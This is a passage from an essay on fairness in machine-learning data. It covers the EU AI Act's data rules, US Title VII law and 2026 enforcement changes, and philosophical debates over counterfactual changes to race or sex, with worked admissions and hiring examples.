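Article 10 does not mention counterfactual records, but parts of it could be read to allow them. Developers must address gaps and reduce bias, and the Act does not prescribe a method. A combination of datasets may also meet the quality requirements, so a lender could argue that its real files and generated files are representative together.

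The opposite argument is that, in the ordinary sense of the word, a representative record provides information about the people the system will judge, while a counterfactual record describes someone who does not exist. If the causal model is wrong, the record is also arguably an error, and Article 10 requires data to be as free of errors as possible. In the earlier example, a lender that assumed additivity would generate records of disabled women with an average income of 30, although the real average was 22. Adding more of these records would make the data on disabled women less accurate, even though the dataset would look more complete.

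Artificial records are much easier to justify in training data than in test data, because a developer can add them to the training set and then check on real people whether they helped. A test on generated people mostly measures whether the model fits the patterns the generator produces. The safest course is probably to use generated records to fill gaps in the training data, label them clearly, and collect a modest test sample of real people from each important group. If the model works for disabled women in that sample, the lender has a good argument that its data were sufficient for the purpose.

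### US law on repairs that use a protected attribute

Under the EU amendment, bias correction is a substantial public interest, but in the United States it may itself be unlawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, prohibits both disparate treatment and unjustified disparate impact. An employer that changes a procedure to avoid disparate impact can commit disparate treatment by doing so.

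New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. The Court did not decide whether such a step also violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

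The Justice Department has since taken a much broader position. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June, states that even neutral measures are intentional discrimination "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". On that view, an employer that reweights its training data to equalise hiring rates between racial groups would risk liability, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race. Courts can reject the government's interpretation.

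The legal risk depends on which repair the employer chooses. Title VII expressly forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. That probably rules out ranking job applicants within their own group and adjusting each applicant's test score to its counterfactual value. The law is less clear on changing the training data. An employer that did this could distinguish its case from *Ricci* by pointing out that it changed the data before anyone applied, took no result away from anyone, and judges all applicants by the same rule. Its position is stronger still if it corrects wrong labels by the same standard for every group, because it can defend the corrections as making the data more accurate.

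Data repairs could also help the other side. A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

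A model trained on better data could be that alternative if an applicant showed that it predicts job performance equally well and rejects fewer Black candidates. The Office of Legal Counsel wants to make all three steps easier for employers. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related, require stricter proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, and require specific evidence that the alternative works as well.

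### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give such cases low priority, and many have since changed their regulations. Summaries by Ogletree, Wipfli's *Changing disparate impact enforcement creates new compliance challenges for lenders*, HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) include these changes:

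| Agency | Area | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Programmes with federal funding | Removed disparate impact from its rules, December 2025 |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | Housing | Proposed to drop its rule and leave the question to the courts, February 2026 |
| Departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor | Programmes with federal funding | Removed disparate impact from their rules, May to July 2026 |
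| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Employment | Withdrew two guidance documents almost 40 years old, June 2026 |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's credit rule has applied since July. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

However, the agencies cannot repeal a statute. HR Law Watch points out that Title VII still contains its disparate impact provision, that applicants can still sue under it, and that the courts will decide whether it is constitutional. Statistics also remain useful in cases about intent. The National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability Title VI Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department's rule for federally funded programmes allows data on unequal outcomes as evidence of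 deliberate discrimination.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rules. Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that the state said could disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. A nationwide lender may therefore have to show one regulator that its model does not produce unjustified disparities, and show another that it did not use race to remove them.

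## Whether a protected attribute can be changed on its own

Swapped names, repaired incomes and edited photographs all rely on the idea that someone could be the same person with a different race or sex. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that anyone who thinks race is a product of social history rather than biology should reject this idea. Researchers can't change an applicant's race in the middle of a decision, but they can send in two applications instead. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the difference between those applications is race.

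### The argument step by step

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to the causal graphs used in research on fair algorithms:

1. To answer a counterfactual question, a causal model changes the equation for one variable and leaves the others as they are. This requires *modularity*, meaning that each mechanism can change without disturbing the rest.
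2. Race and sex consist partly of the social facts that a causal graph draws as their effects, such as where people live, what they study and how others treat them.
3. Changing those facts therefore changes what it means to belong to the race or sex, and the mechanisms are not modular.
4. So the question of what would have happened to "the same person" of another race has no definite content.

In the lender's model, the first premise allows someone to replace the equation for sex with "man" and keep the equations for income and the decision. The second premise casts doubt on the arrow from sex to income. A cause is separate from its effect and comes before it. August, for example, does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is part of summer.

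Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is Catholicism. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". If the graph is modular, every Catholic could attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead without otherwise changing Catholicism or its effects. They claim that Mass helps to define the religion, even though individual Catholics can skip it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the second premise with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind. But the rejections would not be a serious social wrong like sex discrimination unless people with attached earlobes were also steered into certain subjects and jobs. They conclude that when we object to sex discrimination, we must mean more by "sex" than a bodily trait.

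The example is good evidence that social facts make discrimination serious, but weaker evidence that they are part of sex or race. One could hold that race is only ancestry and appearance, and that acting on it is especially wrong because of its consequences in a particular society. Someone with that view can reject the second premise and keep the causal graph. In *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu (2026) describes this ongoing dispute as a tension between defining race by social differences and requiring a cause to make a difference when other things are equal.

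### An admissions decision with three answers

In the Berkeley admissions case, the gap in admission rates between men and women disappears when one compares applicants to the same department. Judea Pearl, who developed structural causal models, holds the department fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that men's and women's different choices of department are part of what sex means in that society.

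An invented college has 600 places in maths and 200 in English, and neither department considers applicants' sex. Of 1,000 men, 700 apply for maths and 300 for English. Of 1,000 women, 300 apply for maths and 700 for English. Maths therefore admits 60% of its applicants and English 20%, so the college admits 48% of the men and 32% of the women. How many of the women would have been admitted had they been men depends heavily on whether their sex can be changed without also changing which department they applied to.

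| What changes | What stays fixed | Women admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex on the form | Each woman's choice of department | 32 |
| Sex and choice of department | Each department's admission rate | 48 |
| Sex and choice of department | Each department's number of places | 40 |

In the last row, 1,400 people apply for the 600 places in maths and 600 for the 200 in English, which lowers the men's rate to 40% as well. Depending on the row, being a woman lowered these applicants' admission rate by 0, 16 or 8 percentage points.

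The last row does not refute causal models, because a larger model could include the number of places. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further, arguing that if as many women as men applied for maths, it would no longer be "a male-y thing", and professors might judge applicants of both sexes differently. Admissions records from the existing college contain no information about such a change.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts that racial categories carry associated traits but denies that this makes counterfactuals meaningless. On his account, membership depends on actual or presumed descent, which can stay fixed while the other traits vary. A file that combines one race with a background typical of another is unusual, but a decision-maker can still respond to it. There are then many effects of race, with two at the extremes. Let y(z, v) be the average decision for group z and background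 v:

all-else-equal effect = Σ_v [y(1, v) − y(0, v)] × ρ(v)

within-race effect = Σ_v y(1, v) × q₁(v) − Σ_v y(0, v) × q₀(v)

The first formula uses the same mix of backgrounds, ρ, for both groups, while the second uses each group's own mix, q₁ or q₀. In the invented college, with women as group 1, the effect of sex is zero under the first formula and −16 percentage points under the second.

Leavitt also reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to test whether Hispanic voters favour a Hispanic candidate. In the same data, he found a preference when he estimated the within-race effect but none when he estimated the all-else-equal effect. Both comparisons are well defined, which answers the strongest version of the objection. But much of the objection remains, because the data cannot be used to determine which comparison amounts to discrimination.

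### What this means for training data

A trained model returns a decision for any record it is given, including a counterfactual one. Deciding which record describes the applicant's counterpart is harder, and anyone who repairs or generates data has to do this for every record. A program that changes only "she" to "he" in a job reference keeps everything else the same. A lender that changes a woman's recorded sex and also raises her income lets a second trait change with sex. Repairing other traits but leaving working hours unchanged is an intermediate choice. Methods that add up the effects of sex and disability also assume that each attribute keeps its meaning when combined with the other.

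Path-specific methods, which involve choosing which causal paths are acceptable, do not avoid the problem. They still begin by switching race from one value to another in a diagram (Phenomenal World, 2019).

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses an imagined hiring test in which a man and a woman with similar résumés attend interviews, both wearing make-up and a skirt. One could say that only sex differs, or that the man is also breaking a convention that the woman is following, so the test partly measures how employers react to unconventional dress. The face-editing program described earlier tended to remove make-up when it turned women into men but left hair length unchanged, and its users had chosen neither result.

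Changing only the protected attribute can also produce records that match very few real people. Mossé and colleagues point out that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" may turn a résumé that fits many white applicants into one that fits very few Black applicants. If a lender adds thousands of such records, its model learns about Black applicants from unrepresentative examples. Giving each group its own typical background makes the records more realistic but brings back the differences the lender was trying to remove.

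### Changing what a decision-maker perceives

One reply is to ask what the clerk would have done if he had *believed* the applicant was of another race, instead of what would have happened if she had been. Mossé and colleagues attribute this proposal to Greiner and Rubin. It does not require imagining a different life for the applicant, because the change is to what the clerk believes at a stated time. An experimenter can make that change by putting a different name on the file.

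Names do not always work as intended, and Leavitt shows how to allow for this. Suppose a change of name lowers the share of applicants invited to interview by 3 percentage points, but only 60% of recruiters would see the two names as belonging to different races. The effect among those recruiters is

change in invitations / change in perceived race = 3 / 0.6 = 5 percentage points

This assumes that no recruiter takes each name to signal the race the other was meant to signal, and that the name affects decisions only through what recruiters perceive. It also assumes that recruiters who see no difference in race see no other difference either, for example in social class. Recruiters who do see a difference in race may also draw conclusions about class, which Leavitt treats as part of the effect.

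*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that this reply only moves the problem to the clerk's perception. It cites studies in which Black-sounding names prompted beliefs about income and criminal records, and in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. On this view, perceiving a person's race affects how someone understands the rest of the file.

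Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is a prosecutor reading about two people, one Black and one white, arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Giving both files the same location also creates a difference between them, because the prosecutor expects to see a Black person arrested there and is surprised to see a white one. Similarly, a clean record may suggest more restraint in someone the police were more likely to arrest. If a prosecutor charges such a person less often than a white person with an identical record, is that discrimination against white people? Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the answer depends on how prosecutors ought to treat people whose risks of arrest were unequal.

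The reply preserves the case for name-swap tests and for training on swapped text, but it leaves out most of the discrimination that came before the decision. The clerk's beliefs about an applicant this year did not lower the applicant's wages ten years ago, so changing those beliefs cannot justify raising the income in her file. A researcher could run separate tests on employers, schools and landlords, but would then need a causal model to work out how their decisions combined. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that past discrimination cannot be fully separated from the present decision, because it helped create the clerk's beliefs.

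### Changing the components one by one

Sen and Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes a person's name, skin tone, neighbourhood and dialect. An experimenter can change one stick at a time, so it is clear what each test measures. Some sticks, such as neighbourhood and schooling, reflect earlier discrimination, so the method can capture effects that a test of the clerk's beliefs would miss.

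The effect of changing one element of race, such as a name, is not the effect of race, and the elements may not be independent. Kohler-Hausmann has suggested that changing one can alter the whole set. For example, if researchers sent employers in a city a huge number of applications from people called Jamal, the employers might revise their view of how common the name is and what it signifies.

Mossé and colleagues develop the idea with the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. These explanations do not compete, but they belong in separate models, one with exact shades and one with broad colours. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade too, and the shade does not need to stay fixed. In the same way, race can be a broad description of many detailed facts about a person.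 Changing her race then means changing some of those facts, so the overlap that worried Hu and Kohler-Hausmann is to be expected.

The two models are compatible only if different detailed changes have roughly the same effect. The bird example meets this condition, since any change from a shade of red to a shade of blue stops the bird from pecking. Race may not meet it. On a résumé, one could change "Greg" to "Jamal", or replace Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If the first change lowers an applicant's score by 2 points and the second by 10, there is no single effect of race, and any average depends on how much weight each change gets.

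Whether the effects agree is largely an empirical matter, according to Mossé and colleagues, so an employer can test it by making several such changes to the same applications and comparing the results. If the effects differ widely, training on swapped names alone will probably not change how the model responds to universities. The employer also has to consider whether the two universities differ in ways that matter for the job. Even a complete set of tests would not explain how an applicant came to live in her neighbourhood or attend her school, so a lender could not use the results to determine what her income should have been.

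### Working back from the outcome

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid changing the protected attribute. They use a *backtracking counterfactual*, keeping every equation in the causal model and working out what would have had to be different at the start for the outcome to be different.

Their example is an employer that offers a job to anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority group. Let A be 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, and let X be a qualification score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The employer makes an offer if

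A = 1 or X > 0

The calculation has four steps:

1. Keep each person's group and all the equations as they are.
2. Decide which background factors people could have changed, and draw new values for them. Here these are the factors behind X.
3. Keep only the draws that lead to a job offer.
4. Compare the qualifications in those draws between the groups.

In the majority group, every score leads to an offer, so the scores of applicants with offers average 0 and half of them are negative. In the minority group, only positive scores lead to an offer, and they average about 0.8. Bynum and colleagues call these two distributions the groups' *opportunities*, and the employer's rule is unfair because they differ. One can also measure the effort needed to get an offer. A minority applicant with a score of −1 must gain more than one point, while a majority applicant with the same score already has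 an offer.

The method never involves changing anyone's race, so it does not require modularity. It can also detect discrimination that occurred before the decision. Bynum and colleagues simulated a hiring process with age group as the protected attribute and two qualifications. When neither qualification depended on age, any model that ignored age and age-related circumstances gave everyone equal opportunities. When unequal circumstances had affected one of the qualifications, no model gave everyone equal opportunities. Even a model that made random predictions failed, because the people it picked from each group still had that group's qualifications.

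Some models can pass the test if one instead decides that the unequal qualification is morally acceptable and leaves it out of the comparison. Bynum and colleagues faced the same kind of choice with the law school data. When they counted the entrance exam score as part of a student's opportunity, all four models they tested failed, including a random one and one built to be counterfactually fair.

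Even a lottery can fail this test, so the test partly measures the society that the applicants come from, and a failure does not prove that the employer did anything wrong. The method can show a lender that women need better qualifications than men to get a loan, but it does not produce a counterfactual record, such as a male version of a woman's file, to train on. It also still needs a causal model and a decision about what people could have changed.

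### Removing the injustice instead of the attribute

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a test based on imagining a change to the society. A piece of evidence passes if it would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Records of past crimes help to predict where crime will happen, but often only because segregation and a lack of investment concentrated poverty in certain districts, so such records fail the test. Camera footage of a crime passes because a camera would record the event in a just society too.

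They think a postcode fails as evidence of creditworthiness because it reflects unequal access to wealth between races. This seems to explain much of its predictive value to a lender. But richer people might still live near one another in a society without racial injustice, so a postcode could keep some of that value. A simple pass or fail may therefore be too crude.

Critics could object that a world without segregation is as hard to imagine as the same person being of another race. Loi and colleagues answer that many mechanisms clearly do not depend on injustice, such as the optics of a camera or the effect of a drug on the body. For other mechanisms, they think reasonable confidence is enough. This standard works better for sorting evidence into broad classes than for calculating a person's income in a just world.

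The test brings past injustice into the assessment but does not always lead to a correction. Loi and colleagues say that if diabetes makes a drug less effective, doctors may take this into account even when poverty contributed to the diabetes. By similar reasoning, a lender could probably use an applicant's actual income, since a low income would make repayment harder in a just society too. The test would then exclude her postcode but leave the effect of wage discrimination in place.

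How the lender uses the prediction also matters. Loi and colleagues advise caution about imposing a burden on the basis of evidence that fails the test, but regard the failure as a further reason to offer support. A postcode might therefore be a poor reason to refuse a loan but a good reason to offer a subsidised one.

### Stating the assumptions openly

The remaining reply is that a causal graph is a public statement of what its author thinks is true and fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann largely agree. They praise Pearl for making researchers state their causal assumptions, and they want diagrams that also show which social facts make up a category. Mossé and colleagues likewise want researchers to write down which facts make up race and how much each one counts, so that others can challenge the list.

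In the US Supreme Court case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, an employer had dismissed a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have dismissed. Both sides changed his sex, but they disagreed about whether to hold fixed the sex of the people he was attracted to or his sexual orientation. No further facts about the dismissal could have settled that disagreement.

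Some fields already give moral grounds for choosing which differences between groups to remove. Leavitt describes health care research that follows a US Institute of Medicine definition, under which patients' needs and preferences can justify differences in treatment. Researchers compare racial groups with the same distribution of health but leave their income differences in place. He contrasts this with a review of political science experiments that show people profiles with randomly chosen traits. In 88% of the articles, every value of a trait was equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their choice of distribution.

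Under this reply, all the methods of repairing data remain available, including those that correct for discrimination before the decision, but one can no longer claim that a calculation can detect discrimination without a moral judgement. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that claim was always mistaken, because calling something discrimination both describes and condemns it.

Disclosing the assumptions also does not settle who chooses them, and a lender may prefer the ones that cost it least. The lender should therefore record in its dataset description which features it changed, which it kept and why, and then repeat the repair under the main alternative assumptions. For the woman with an income of 34,000 in the earlier example, this would show that her result depends on how the argument about pay is settled, but not on the one about working hours.
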